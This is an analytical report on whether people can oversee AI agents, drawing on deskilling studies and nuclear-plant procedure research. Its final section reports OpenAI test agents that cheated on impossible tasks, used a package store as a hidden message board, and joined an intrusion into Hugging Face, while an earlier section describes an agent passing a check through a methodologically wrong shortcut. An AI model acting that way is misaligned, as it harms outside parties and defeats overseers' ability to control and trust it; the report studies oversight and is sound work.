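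Mitchell and colleagues also discuss the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that authorising an agent's actions demands much more attention than evaluating search results. This explains why adapting would be harder, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt. Experienced users of Claude Code, who approve fewer actions individually but interrupt more often when something looks odd, may already be adapting. Mitchell and colleagues partly accept another objection, that better explanations and logs would help, but they point out that people need the same fading skills to use an explanation. The case of the nurses who followed a wrong prediction with the patient's data in front of them supports this point.

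### A right answer by the wrong method

During fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh saw how easily a failure can escape notice. The scientists were testing agents on ordinary research tasks. In one task, the agent had video data on fruit flies moving around while a small light went on and off. It had to find each fly's average speed with the light on and with it off, then average the results over all the flies. The agent produced a tidy file, and its numbers fell within the range the team had set as correct.

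When the scientists reviewed the agent's method, they found that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly's speeds happened to be close to the group's average. Ryo, the lead researcher, called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

An agent can get the right number with the wrong method. Suppose five flies speed up by 2, 9, 10, 11 and 18 millimetres a second when the light comes on. The average is 10, and an agent that looks only at the third fly also gets 10. If it had picked the first fly, it would have reported 2. An agent that uses one fly will pass a check of the final number whenever that fly happens to match the average, and the check can't show what the agent will do with the next video.

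People found this error, so human review can catch such mistakes. But these reviewers were specialists who knew how the calculation should go, they had time, and nothing depended on the result in the meantime. Passi and Singh chose their cases to illustrate difficulties and do not estimate how often agents take such shortcuts.

They use the fieldwork to derive four conditions for effective oversight. Supervisors need to know what the system can do and how it fails, observe what it is doing, have control over its behaviour, and be able to intervene in time. The last condition depends on the other three. The engineer at the telephone company has control, since she can halt the agent at any moment. But because she does not know that it fills in a required field when it gets stuck, and her log does not show that it has begun to do this, she has no reason to halt it.

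In the systems Passi and Singh observed, builders mostly provided ways to intervene and some control, but neglected knowledge and observation. Passi and Singh think this is partly because a confirmation prompt is much easier to add than a usable account of what an agent has done. They also warn that an agent that nearly always works may be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because its users grow complacent.

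### Responsibility without power

When OpenAI announced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users, "you're always in control." Passi and Singh quote this as an example of companies making users responsible for preventing harm. Users who lack the first two conditions don't have the means to meet that responsibility.

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish named the result a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone gives way in a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the person nearest to the failure may similarly absorb the blame and protect those who designed and deployed the system. At the telephone company, investigators would find that the engineer launched the run, had the power to halt it and did not. They might never ask who designed a log that hid the change of method, or who scheduled the switch-off for six.

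Laws that require human oversight can have the same effect. Under the EU AI Act, overseers of high-risk systems are supposed to notice anomalies and guard against their own tendency to trust the machine too much. Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules list what overseers must be able to do, with little regard for whether people can realistically do it at each decision. They cite, among others, Ben Green, a critic of laws that rely on human oversight. A law can make a company appoint a supervisor for the night, but the supervisor will still struggle to watch a quiet screen for longer than half an hour.

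A legal duty may still help if it gives someone the authority to halt a system that managers want to keep running. The criticism is strongest when a company or regulator treats merely appointing a supervisor as proof that the system is safe.

### Do people lose the skill?

The best-known measurement of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how well doctors did without the software once they were used to it. Four Polish centres introduced it in late 2021 and then switched it on or off according to the date. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before its introduction with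 648 unassisted ones from the three months after.

The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of examinations in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

The software may not be the cause. Doctors and patients were not randomly assigned to the two periods, and Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, argues that the patients probably differed in ways that the statistical adjustments missed. The centres also became much busier, and hurried doctors might find fewer adenomas with or without AI. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The study lacked data on how long the doctors spent looking, so it could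 not rule out this explanation.

Two of the study's figures fit poorly with a simple loss of skill. With the software on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, no better than before it was introduced. They also carried out nearly half of the later examinations without it, so they were still getting regular practice. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had become less motivated and less focused when they worked without it. If so, the study is evidence about attention more than about forgotten skill, which would still be bad for oversight because supervisors need both.

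A Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations in three phases: before they had the software, while they used it and after they stopped using it. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more (a polyp is a growth that may or may not be an adenoma).

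| | Polish study | Norwegian trial, experienced doctors | Norwegian trial, inexperienced doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of doctors | 19 | 6 | 7 |
| Detection before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| Detection with AI | 25.3% | 26.7% | 39.5% |
| Later detection without AI | 22.4% | 27.2% | 36.3% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they used it. After they stopped using it, their results did not differ significantly from their initial results, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so the estimate for this group is rough.

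The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Both report odds ratios, which compare the odds of finding a growth after exposure to AI with the odds before. The ratio is 0.69 in the Polish study (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89) and 0.93 for the experienced Norwegian doctors (0.76 to 1.12). A true ratio of 0.8 lies within both intervals and would lower a doctor's detection rate from 28% to about 24%. The comparison is loose because the studies counted different growths, but both results are compatible with a modest loss. The Norwegian result is also compatible with no loss. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss among clinicians in only one study, the Polish one.

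Neither study examined anything like a rare emergency. Colonoscopists find a growth in roughly one examination in four, and they still handle the instrument themselves while the software marks spots. The supervisor of an agent hands over the whole task and may wait years for a serious failure. Her skills could fade much further than the doctors' did, so the Norwegian result offers limited reassurance, though the Polish result cannot establish that her skills will fade.

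*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reports an experiment closer to software work, in which 29 students did coding tasks with AI and 26 without. The students with AI scored higher on average (0.89 against 0.69) and took about half as long on the third task. But immediately afterwards, only 48% of them could accurately recall a line of the code, compared with 85% of the others. In a later test, 41% of the students who had used AI could not recall any line, compared with 4% of those who had worked without AI.

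These students lacked a detailed picture of the work in front of them, which Bainbridge thought people need, as well as skill, when they take over. They had not lost a skill, and the experiment did not ask them to rescue a failing program. Part of the difference may reflect the shorter time they spent with the code, but a supervisor who delegates to save time will also spend less time with the work.

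### What might keep supervisors capable

Mitchell and colleagues collect many possible remedies from earlier research and add some of their own. They do not test any of them.

Deliberate friction makes the supervisor think before she approves. She might write down her own judgement before she sees the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as "what evidence would change your mind?" At the telephone company, the engineer could note before the run how many rejected records she expects. If she wrote "several hundred" and the log then listed almost none, she would have a reason to look further. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people may dislike systems that reduce overreliance, so a company will be tempted to remove the friction. The friction also has to be rare, or the supervisor will click through it as she does other prompts. Mitchell and colleagues suggest reserving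 approval for decisions that need human judgement and grouping related actions for joint review.

Rotation moves people between tasks, or between work with the agent and the same work without it. The Polish centres in effect did this when they switched the software on and off by date, and detection still fell. The centres had no comparison group of doctors who used the software every day, so rotation may have prevented a larger fall, but the result is a reason not to rely on rotation alone.

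Supervisors could practice the task without the agent. Bainbridge proposed a short period of hands-on control in every shift or, where that was impossible, time on a simulator. Early experiments on automation support this indirectly, since people who kept more of the task lost less awareness. At the telephone company, the engineer might copy one small batch by hand each week and deal with the rejected records herself.

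Bainbridge pointed out that drills are limited because nobody can simulate an unknown fault. A trainer can, however, use faults that are unknown to the trainee and teach general ways of investigating them. Bainbridge thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence that the instructions lack.

Mitchell and colleagues also propose planting known errors in an agent's output and giving supervisors who miss them a break or more training. Anthropic's trial with planted commands shows that a company can measure detection this way, but measuring detection does not improve it. Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing a computer's failures to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting the computer. Planting errors in rehearsals instead of live runs would partly avoid this problem, but it would test people when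 they are most alert.

Other remedies change the organisation instead of the supervisor. Passi and Singh want builders to let users click on part of a result and see the steps that produced it. They want the organisations that deploy agents to secure access to the logs before anything goes wrong, and to give supervisors enough time and staff. Mitchell and colleagues add that whoever approves an agent's work should not benefit from its approval. At the telephone company, this would rule out the engineer who has to finish the migration by six. These recommendations come from fieldwork and earlier research, and neither work reports a trial of them.

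Even these sceptics do not want to remove people. Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody can list in advance everything a flexible agent might do, so somebody has to judge its actions while it runs. The technical limits and automatic checks that the fourth view relies on are also hard to design without such a list. Bainbridge recommended a reliable automatic response to failures that happen too fast for people to handle. Where that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the process should not be built.

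A company that does go ahead can limit the harm an inattentive supervisor does. At the telephone company, the old database goes off at six unless somebody intervenes, so stopping a bad switch depends on someone being alert in the middle of the night. The company could instead keep the old database running until somebody other than the engineer has seen an independent comparison of the records and approved the switch. If that person were asleep, the migration would be late, but no customer would get a wrong bill.

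## Do departures from procedure help or do harm?

Supporters of better procedures worry more that people will break good rules. A rule that nobody may switch off the old database without approval, for example, protects customers only if people obey it even when they are tired and sure that all is well. Supporters of trained judgement worry more about bad rules, because an engineer who follows every line of her runbook may carry out a step that does damage. The nuclear industry has experienced both problems, and researchers have used its simulators to study what happens when crews go beyond the written procedures.

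### The missing alarm at Palo Verde

At 4:34 a.m. on 14 March 1993, a tube burst in a steam generator at Palo Verde's second reactor. The tubes carry radioactive water from the reactor through a separate supply of clean water, whose steam drives the turbine. Radioactive water began leaking into the clean water at about 240 gallons a minute. The remedy is to isolate the damaged steam generator, which the crew did 2 hours and 53 minutes after the rupture, according to NRC's *Information Notice No. 93-56* (1993).

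Several operators had correctly suspected a ruptured tube within minutes, before they shut the reactor down at 4:47. A radiation monitor on the steam line had alarmed almost at once, but it was probably detecting nitrogen-16, a short-lived substance that forms only while the chain reaction is running, so the alarm stopped a minute or two after the shutdown. An automatic safety signal had closed the line to another set of monitors. A third monitor was out of calibration, and its alarm was set to protect people outside the plant, far above the level needed to detect a ruptured tube.

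That is why no alarm was active either time the crew reached the procedure's test for a ruptured tube. The test covered only alarms active at that moment, so the result was negative and led the crew to the procedure for an ordinary shutdown. They could not use that procedure because the water level in the pressurizer was too low. At 5:02 they turned to the plant's functional recovery procedure, a guideline for restoring safety functions.

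This procedure had its own test for a ruptured tube. An earlier step reopened the line to the closed-off monitors, but the contaminated water needed about nine minutes to reach them, and the crew got to the test first. Roughly five minutes after they had answered no again, two independent monitors alarmed. The operators knew what this meant. The rules, however, did not let them repeat the step or make a new diagnosis until they had finished the procedure, and they entered the tube rupture procedure only at 6:45. Had they acted on the alarms, they could have entered it more than an hour earlier. (Managers then added to the delay by changing shifts before the crew isolated the steam generator.)

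According to the inspectors' report, NRC (1993), the crew complied because they feared making some other accident worse if they were wrong about the tube, and because they believed the recovery procedure was keeping the public safe. Their caution was reasonable. In the first minutes they had also considered a stuck relief valve, because the pipe behind it was hot from an old leak. At Three Mile Island, an old leak had led operators to dismiss signs of a valve that really was stuck.

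The NRC's inspectors judged that the Palo Verde crew's move to the recovery procedure was procedurally correct, since the plant's rules required it when the diagnosis failed to identify a better procedure. Massaiu treats the move as the crew's own innovation, which would make Palo Verde a success for departing from procedure. The inspectors' account deserves more weight because it is more detailed and draws on interviews with the crew. It shows the crew working around the failed diagnosis within the rules. The event shows most clearly that compliance can do harm, since it led to a long delay and more radioactivity on the clean side of the plant than a quicker response would have caused. The harm was tolerable because the plant reached a safe state and the inspectors found no release beyond the site.

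The crew did take one step before the procedure had led them to a diagnosis. Before the shutdown, on suspicion alone, they set valves so that contaminated steam would not escape into the air. The inspectors thought this might have prevented a release.

Afterwards the plant changed the test to check whether monitor readings were rising or had recently triggered an alarm. The telephone company could likewise include recent events in its checks. If a runbook step required operators to check at two o'clock whether the new database was rejecting records, they would find that it was not, even though the burst of rejections shortly before was the best clue to what had gone wrong.

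### Three studies in the Halden simulator

Researchers at the Halden laboratory in Norway recreated the Palo Verde problem in a full simulator of a pressurized water reactor and tested 14 crews from one Swedish plant. The study was designed to test methods of predicting human reliability, not to measure departures from procedure (NRC 2009). But in the version of the tube rupture without radiation readings, nine of the 14 crews went to the right recovery procedure although they had not met any written condition for moving to it. Massaiu reports that in this and another difficult scenario, the crews that made their own decisions mostly succeeded, while those that followed the text to the letter failed, typically because they ran out of time.

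Many of the analysts had assumed that crews would follow procedures strictly, so their predictions were wrong. Some observers attributed the result to a relaxed Swedish attitude to procedures. Halden therefore invited five crews from three plants in the United States, where operators are known for strict compliance, and tested them on three simulated emergencies.

In one of these, coolant leaked out of the reactor's circuit into another building, and no step in the procedures could isolate the leak. Massaiu lists 13 actions that crews took in response without direction from the procedures, such as sending someone to look, studying plant diagrams and trying the valves again. Three crews took 11 or 12 of these actions. One of the other two took three and the other took one, and he counts neither as having tried to find and isolate the leak beyond following the procedures. One of these two crews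 came from the same plant as two of the three more active crews, so a plant's policy does not fully determine how its crews behave.

The other crew was so reluctant to act without written authority that it paged back and forth looking for a sentence to justify switching off heaters that had started automatically and were working against its attempt to lower the pressure. Crews from the other plants simply switched them off.

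A second emergency was a loss of heat sink, in which the steam generators can no longer carry heat away and the crew has to cool the core with emergency pumps. The two strictest crews depended on these pumps for 118 and 137 minutes, and the other three for 57, 73 and 96 minutes. Both strict crews, and none of the others, also cooled the reactor too far, which can endanger the steel vessel around the core. Both strict crews and one of the more flexible crews had trouble with tanks that inject extra water when the pressure falls. The strict crews were not consistently faster or slower than the flexible crews at the main actions.

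The figure of about 60% for departures with good consequences comes from the third study, which covered six crews from the same Swedish plant. Crews that often departed from procedure performed neither better nor worse overall than crews that seldom did. But in the better-performing crews, a higher share of departures turned out well. The correlation was only medium, but it suggests that the quality of a crew's decisions matters more than its willingness to depart from procedure.

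*Adaptive Automation in Control Rooms* (Fernandes, Bisio and Bye, 2024) gives a higher figure, reporting that 67% of crews' departures had positive consequences. Both figures come from Halden's 2013 experiment with Swedish operators and use the same definition of a departure. Massaiu cites the preliminary results, while Fernandes and colleagues cite the final results, published in 2017. The 67% should therefore replace the 60%, not count as independent support for it. The experiment also tested whether an experienced technical adviser or a digital tool that displayed the procedure's aim would help the crews, so some of the successful departures may have had support that an ordinary crew lacks.

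### A closer look at the American crews

In *Biased Decision Making in Realistic Extra-Procedural Nuclear Control Room Scenarios*, Andersen, Kozin and Maier (2018) reviewed the recordings of the five American crews in two of their emergencies, looking for two biases. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes, and it helps to explain fixation. Misapplied expertise is the use of habits from a familiar setting in one that only resembles it. The American operators were at risk of this second bias because they were running a simulated Swedish plant.

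In one emergency, two steam generators were damaged, and a large rupture in one almost hid a small leak in the other. A crew that assumed only one generator was faulty could explain the radiation from the small leak as "shine", meaning radiation from the large rupture reaching nearby detectors. Some crews first thought that generator 3's detectors were picking up shine from generator 2, then decided it was the other way round, still assuming that only one generator was faulty.

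Only two of the five crews worked out that both steam generators were damaged. All the crews tried to get local samples at the start, but all except crew 5 gave up after they entered the emergency procedures. Crew 5 spoke from early on of "ruptured steam generator or generators", asked for samples, and followed up until it had the results. The other successful crew found out when a role-player acting as a plant worker rang the control room with the readings. Andersen and colleagues suspect that procedures which do not require a diagnosis discourage people from looking for one. If so, a symptom-based procedure makes the crew less likely to notice when it no longer fits the situation.

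The other emergency was the leak that nobody could isolate. An experienced operator and trainer scored each crew from one to five on three tasks.

| | Searched for the leaks beyond the procedures | Identifying the leak in the reactor's circuit | Identifying the leak in the heat removal system | Cooling the reactor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crew 1 | to a limited extent | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3.3 |
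| Crew 2 | yes | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |
| Crew 3 | no | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4 | 2.3 |
| Crew 4 | no | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 2.0 |
| Crew 5 | yes | 2 | 4.5 | 1 | 2.5 |

The crews that searched scored higher on average. But two of the three tasks were to identify leaks, which a crew could hardly do well without searching, so the scoring partly favoured departing from procedure. Every crew also had to cool the reactor, and the searching crews did no better at it than the others. Crew 5, which had handled the two damaged steam generators best, got the lowest score of all. It had moved on before it could see whether an earlier procedure had worked, then tried to repeat that procedure while carrying out the next one. The extra workload may have hurt its cooling.

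A crew's willingness to depart from procedure therefore helped in one emergency and was not enough in the other. Andersen and colleagues call their study exploratory, since one researcher coded the behaviour and the team then compared high-scoring crews with low-scoring ones. Their best evidence against strict compliance is more modest. Searching seems to have slowed crews little, since those that searched reached the procedures' goals about as fast as those that did not, although the fastest crew had not searched.

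### An experiment that gave only some people a procedure

All the evidence so far compares crews that chose how strictly to follow procedures, and the better crews may have felt freer to depart from them. Massaiu notes that less proficient crews often follow procedures mechanically when a situation overwhelms them. In that case, strict compliance would be a result of a crew's difficulties as well as a cause.

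In *Experimental Study on the Effect of a Procedure Under Unexpected Situations*, Takahashi, Karikawa and colleagues (2019) avoided this problem by assigning people to groups at random. Forty students at Tohoku University in Japan each ran a simulated local electricity grid with wind, solar, battery and fuel cell power. They had to keep the voltage steady and shut down each source once a day for inspection, without causing a blackout. All had a basic manual. Half also had a manual of procedures, which included a flowchart for restoring the voltage. They were told to follow the procedures, and during training an experimenter warned them if they strayed.

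Both groups practised until they could handle a set of faults. They then faced normal days, days with the faults they had practised, and days with new faults that the procedures could not resolve. On days with new faults, the procedure group had significantly more blackouts (p < 0.01). On days with familiar faults, it had fewer, though the evidence for that difference was weaker (p = 0.081). Its members' results also varied less in normal conditions and with familiar faults, as supporters of procedures would expect.

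The students' workload ratings suggest a reason. Those with procedures reported more time pressure when a new fault occurred. Takahashi and colleagues think these students tried the flowchart first and improvised only when it failed, by which time they had less time to prevent a blackout.

The experiment has the clearest design of these studies, but it does not isolate the effect of having a procedure, because the groups also differed in what they had practised. While one group followed a flowchart, the other learned to control the grid by its own judgement, sometimes for two hours or more, which was good preparation for the new faults. A company could respond by keeping its runbook and having people practise without it. The students were also novices, and a licensed operator with years of training may be much less dependent on a written procedure.

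### How far the evidence goes

Together, these studies make it hard to defend a ban on departures from procedure. Crews that followed the procedures exactly got into difficulty in several emergencies, one of which had really happened. The cognitive study that the NRC sponsored in 1994 had already found crews departing for good reasons. The same evidence gives much weaker support to a general freedom to depart, for three reasons that have to do with the numbers.

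The samples are small. Nine crews out of 14 is 64%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 84%, and it applies only to crews like those from this one plant. The comparison of strict and flexible American crews is based on only five crews, two of one kind and three of the other.

The researchers also built most of the scenarios so that literal compliance would fail, and this inflates the apparent value of judgement. Some invented figures show by how much. Suppose the telephone company's runbook gives wrong guidance on one night in a hundred, and the engineer becomes suspicious on 80% of those nights and 5% of the others. Over 10,000 nights, she will be suspicious on 80 of the 100 bad nights and 495 of the 9,900 good ones. If she departs from the runbook whenever she is suspicious, only 80 of her 575 departures, or 14%, will come on a night when it is wrong. In a simulator where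 the runbook is wrong in half of the exercises, the figure would be 94%, even though her judgement is the same.

Finally, the percentage of departures that helped does not measure how much good or harm each one did. If 67% of departures help and the rest harm, they do more harm than good once the average harmful one does about twice as much damage as the average helpful one does good. At 60%, the threshold is one and a half times. Some of the other 33% may have made no difference, which would raise the first threshold. But a single decision like cutting the water at Three Mile Island could outweigh many small improvements.

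### What good departures had in common

Massaiu reports that gaps in engineering knowledge, including knowledge of the physics of heat in a reactor, led to bad decisions in the third Halden study. An operator with such a gap may see that a written step is not working but be unable to predict what her own alternative would do.

Good departures also depended on knowing what a step was for. Among the American crews, the supervisor of crew 5 read each procedure aloud in full before anyone acted, while other supervisors read out one step at a time as their operators completed it. A crew that has heard the whole procedure knows what it is meant to achieve, and is more likely to notice when a step no longer serves that purpose. Takahashi and colleagues mention an earlier experiment of their own in which procedures that explained the reasons for the steps helped people with unexpected situations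 more than procedures that only listed the steps in order.

Patience also mattered. The lower-scoring crews in the leak scenario did not wait to see the effects of their actions, so they chose the next procedure based on misleading information. This mistake is more dangerous after a departure from procedure, because the crew needs to know whether a new reading comes from the original fault or from its own intervention.

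Crews needed all this more as an emergency went on. The Halden scenarios lasted longer than ordinary training sessions, and the American crews found the procedures harder to apply in the later stages, even though the researchers had not added new faults. Procedure writers can describe the first minutes of an accident in detail because they know roughly what state the plant starts in. Later, its state depends on what failed, what the crew did about it and when. If the procedures covered 95% of what might happen next at each major turn, they would still fit in 77% of cases after five turns (0.95⁵), but in only 36% after 20. The real figures are unknown and the turns are not independent, but small gaps do add up in this way.

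The strict crews had most of their problems at this stage, when the text had become vaguer and left more to their interpretation. The usual training also prepares them least for this stage.

### Overruling an agent's runbook

In the telephone company example, the runbook tells the agent to correct the format of a rejected record and resubmit it, and the agent is doing so by entering 1 January 1900. The engineer has to decide whether to overrule the step. How much evidence she should want depends on the kind of departure she is considering.

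- Looking further than the runbook asks. She could open twenty of the resubmitted records and compare them with the originals. The crews that searched for the leak lost little by it, so a suspicion is reason enough.
- Adding a precaution. She could make the agent set rejected records aside, or take away its permission to write. The crew at Palo Verde did something similar with the steam valves. She should do this on moderate evidence, provided that she can reverse it and that it would do little harm if the runbook turned out to be right.
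- Removing a protection. If rejections passed 5% and the runbook told her to halt the run, she might be tempted to raise the limit because she was sure the rejected records were unimportant. She would then be relying on her own diagnosis to switch off a safeguard, as the operators at Three Mile Island did, and she should not do it without very strong evidence and a second opinion.

The purpose of the step is enough to decide the case of the false birthdays. Its author wanted every true record to reach the new database, and thousands of identical birthdays show that the step is now filling the database with false ones. An engineer who can state the purpose, and point to an observation that shows the step defeating it, has a much better case for departing from the runbook than one who only feels uneasy. With the invented figures above, if the evidence she requires would turn up on only one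 good night in a thousand, instead of one in twenty, and she still catches 80% of the bad nights, then 89% of her departures will come when the runbook is wrong.

The engineer should also decide early. The students with the flowchart lost time by trying it first. Once she has seen that a step cannot achieve its purpose, letting the agent finish it gains nothing.

Overruling software is harder than departing from a printed procedure. Fernandes and colleagues describe French reactors where a computer system selects the emergency procedure for the crew. During an incident at the Civaux plant in May 1998, the operators decided to take actions that the procedure did not require, and they lost time because they had to work outside the system. When in doubt, they tended to accept its recommendations. In a simulator study of another computerised system, operators always checked the system's conclusions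 but still missed some of its errors. Such errors seem hardest to notice when the false display matches what the operators expect.

The telephone company should therefore give the engineer a quick way to suspend one step of the runbook while its other checks keep running. The runbook should give the reason beside each step and let her repeat a diagnosis whenever new evidence arrives, which the crew at Palo Verde could not do. If she departs from the runbook, she should write down what she changed and what she expects to see, so that she or the next person on shift can tell whether the change worked.

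### What data would settle the question

Nobody yet knows how departures turn out when the written procedure would have worked. Researchers could find out by giving crews some emergencies where the procedure is right, some where it is wrong, and some where it gives no guidance, without telling them which is which. They should assign crews at random to strict or flexible rules, train both groups equally in how the plant works, and let each emergency run for several hours.

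Researchers also need to measure what each departure changed. In a simulator, they can save the state just before a crew departs from procedure, then run the same emergency again with the written step. The difference between the two outcomes would show how much the departure helped or harmed. The people judging the outcomes should not know which version they are looking at. To distinguish a true success rate of 60% from one of 50% with the usual statistical safeguards, researchers would need almost 200 independent departures. In practice they would need more, because decisions by the same crew resemble one another.

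Software companies could collect this evidence more easily than the nuclear industry. The telephone company could copy its databases, replay a recorded migration up to the moment when an engineer overruled the runbook, and then follow the runbook on the copy. It would have to do this for every departure, including those nobody noticed because nothing went wrong, and for nights when an engineer considered departing from the runbook but followed it.

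## Can several people reach one understanding in time?

An engineer who overrules a runbook step has to know what the step does. At the telephone company she can't find this out alone, because the database owner and the duty manager each know something she doesn't. All three could have excellent judgement and the company might still send out wrong bills. Supporters of trained judgement and of better-designed agents think such a group can combine its knowledge in time if it has prepared. Sceptics expect the harm to be done before the group can manage this.

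There are examples on both sides. In March 2011, the staff of the Fukushima Daini nuclear plant worked out what a tsunami had done to their reactors and brought all four to a safe state in under four days. In 2026, by contrast, about eight weeks passed between one of OpenAI's teams seeing an agent misbehave and the company realising that its agents had broken into another company's systems.

### Fukushima Daini in March 2011

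The tsunami that led to several meltdowns at Fukushima Daiichi also struck Fukushima Daini, 12 kilometres away. Daini's four reactors had shut down automatically after the earthquake, but their fuel kept producing heat. The equipment that passed this heat to the sea stood in eight buildings by the shore, and the tsunami wrecked seven of them. *Improved Nuclear Emergency Management System Reflecting Lessons Learned from the Emergency Response* (Kawamura and Narabayashi, 2021) explains that three reactors lost every system for removing heat, a failure the plant had not planned for. Operators could still inject water to keep the fuel covered, but temperature and pressure were rising in the containment.

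The superintendent, Naohiro Masuda, directed the response from a windowless emergency centre, where his staff tracked the plant's condition on whiteboards. One board showed which power supplies, pumps and water tanks were working at each reactor. Staff also posted a forecast of when the containment pressure would reach its limit, so everyone in the room could see how long they had.

Masuda (2014), in *East Japan Earthquake on March 11, 2011 and Emergency Response*, advises leaders to pay attention to what they don't know as well as what they do, and to tell staff whether the situation is getting better or worse. He chose a seat where he could see each team leader's face, which would have helped him judge who had understood what was on the boards.

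The largest unknown was the condition of the buildings by the shore. Somebody had to go and look, in the dark, with a tsunami warning still in force. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2012) counts 155 aftershocks of magnitude 5 or more on the first day, and each one frightened the people in the emergency centre. *The Heroic Mission to Save Fukushima Daini*, an article based on interviews with Masuda and two colleagues, describes how Masuda began writing the time and strength of every aftershock on a whiteboard. Workers stopped to ask what he was doing, and they could see from the list that the gaps between aftershocks were growing.

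He then told them that unless they inspected the buildings that night, they could not start repairs in the morning. Four teams of ten went out. Because they had the list in front of them, they could check whether the danger was falling instead of having to trust him. The inspection began at about nine o'clock according to Kawamura and Narabayashi, at ten according to the article, and at midnight according to Masuda's slides.

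The teams finished at about five in the morning, and Masuda ordered motors, cables and mobile generators from around the country. Some staff proposed running cables from the third reactor, which still had cooling, to the other three. He refused because he did not want to overload the only working cooling system, and had them bring power from a waste-processing building 800 metres away. His slides also list a building at the third reactor among the sources that crews eventually used, so the decision may have been less clear-cut than the article suggests. About 200 people laid nine kilometres of cable in little more than a day, a job that normally takes 20 people a month.

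Meanwhile, the operators prepared in case the repairs came too late. By 6:30 p.m. on 12 March, they were ready to release steam from the first reactor's containment if its pressure rose too far. Cooling resumed at 1:24 a.m. on 14 March, about two hours before they would have needed to do so. Staff had revised the plan whenever they had new readings or the results of an action, and Kawamura and Narabayashi think this continuous planning was one of the main lessons of the response. Masuda describes his part as understanding a problem, considering a response, giving instructions and then starting again.

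### Why Daini succeeded

*The Crisis Response at the Other FUKUSHIMA* (Nakanishi, 2022) credits the plant's survival to better sensemaking, psychological safety (people could speak up without fear), and communication between groups. For *Crisis Management*, Casto (2014) interviewed leaders in the Fukushima accident and other disasters, and concluded that emotions, including awareness of their own possible death, profoundly affected how they thought and acted. The list of aftershocks fits both explanations, because it gave frightened people information about the danger that they could question.

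Daini's success is limited evidence, partly because one outside power line survived and the operators could still read their instruments. Daiichi lost all power, and workers there took batteries from parked cars to restore some readings. A group can't share facts that nobody can measure, so Daiichi's staff might have done no better with Daini's whiteboards. The earthquake also struck on a Friday afternoon, when many people were at work, and about 500 took part in the response. Most of the evidence comes from people who worked for the plant's owner, including Masuda himself and Kawamura. Catholic University (2023), where Masuda gave a lecture, calls Daini a prominent case study in crisis management, so the objection about selected successes applies here too.

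Everyone at Daini also knew from the first minutes that they were in an emergency. They had to find out how bad the damage was and agree on what to do, but nobody had to persuade anyone else that something was wrong. At OpenAI, the staff who had seen the first signs never reached a shared understanding that something was wrong.

### What OpenAI's staff knew, and when

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran the models as agents in isolated environments with some safeguards switched off. Many of the tasks turned out to be impossible, and agents that could not solve them looked for ways to cheat. They used a package store, an internal service meant only to supply them with software, as a message board.

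Three outside researchers later studied the agents' behaviour. Two were from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, a safety laboratory. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

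The dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published about the incident.

| Date in 2026 | What people saw | What they concluded or did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and some forbidden internet access. | OpenAI's report mentions no response. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected a scan of the internal network. Responders traced it to a test whose agents were using the package store as a message board. | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. |
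| 4–6 July | The package store failed under heavy use by agents. Responders found that an intruder had gained administrator control of it. | They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, closed the gaps they had found and rebuilt it. |
| 7 July | | The cybersecurity tests resumed. |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an intrusion. | OpenAI contacted it, as a customer, to find out whether its own data was affected. |
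| 19 July | A monitoring tool detected unusual account activity at 12:03 UTC. | Responders began to stop the tests at 17:37, with no reason yet to connect them with Hugging Face. |
| 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. | OpenAI concluded that its agents had probably carried out the intrusion. |

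The attack on Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July, so OpenAI had three chances to prevent it: in late May, on 27 June and in the first week of July. On 27 June the responders had the right explanation in outline. They knew that agents from a cybersecurity test were communicating through a service meant for something else, but judged that this was not serious enough to stop the test.

### Why the observations did not reach the leaders

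OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand what the communication between agents meant. But some of its staff had seen a board in May, and others had found one in June. The company has only partly explained why the information went no further, and it is still reviewing how it handles such incidents. Wijk and colleagues could not provide the rest of the explanation, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded its investigation process from their work.

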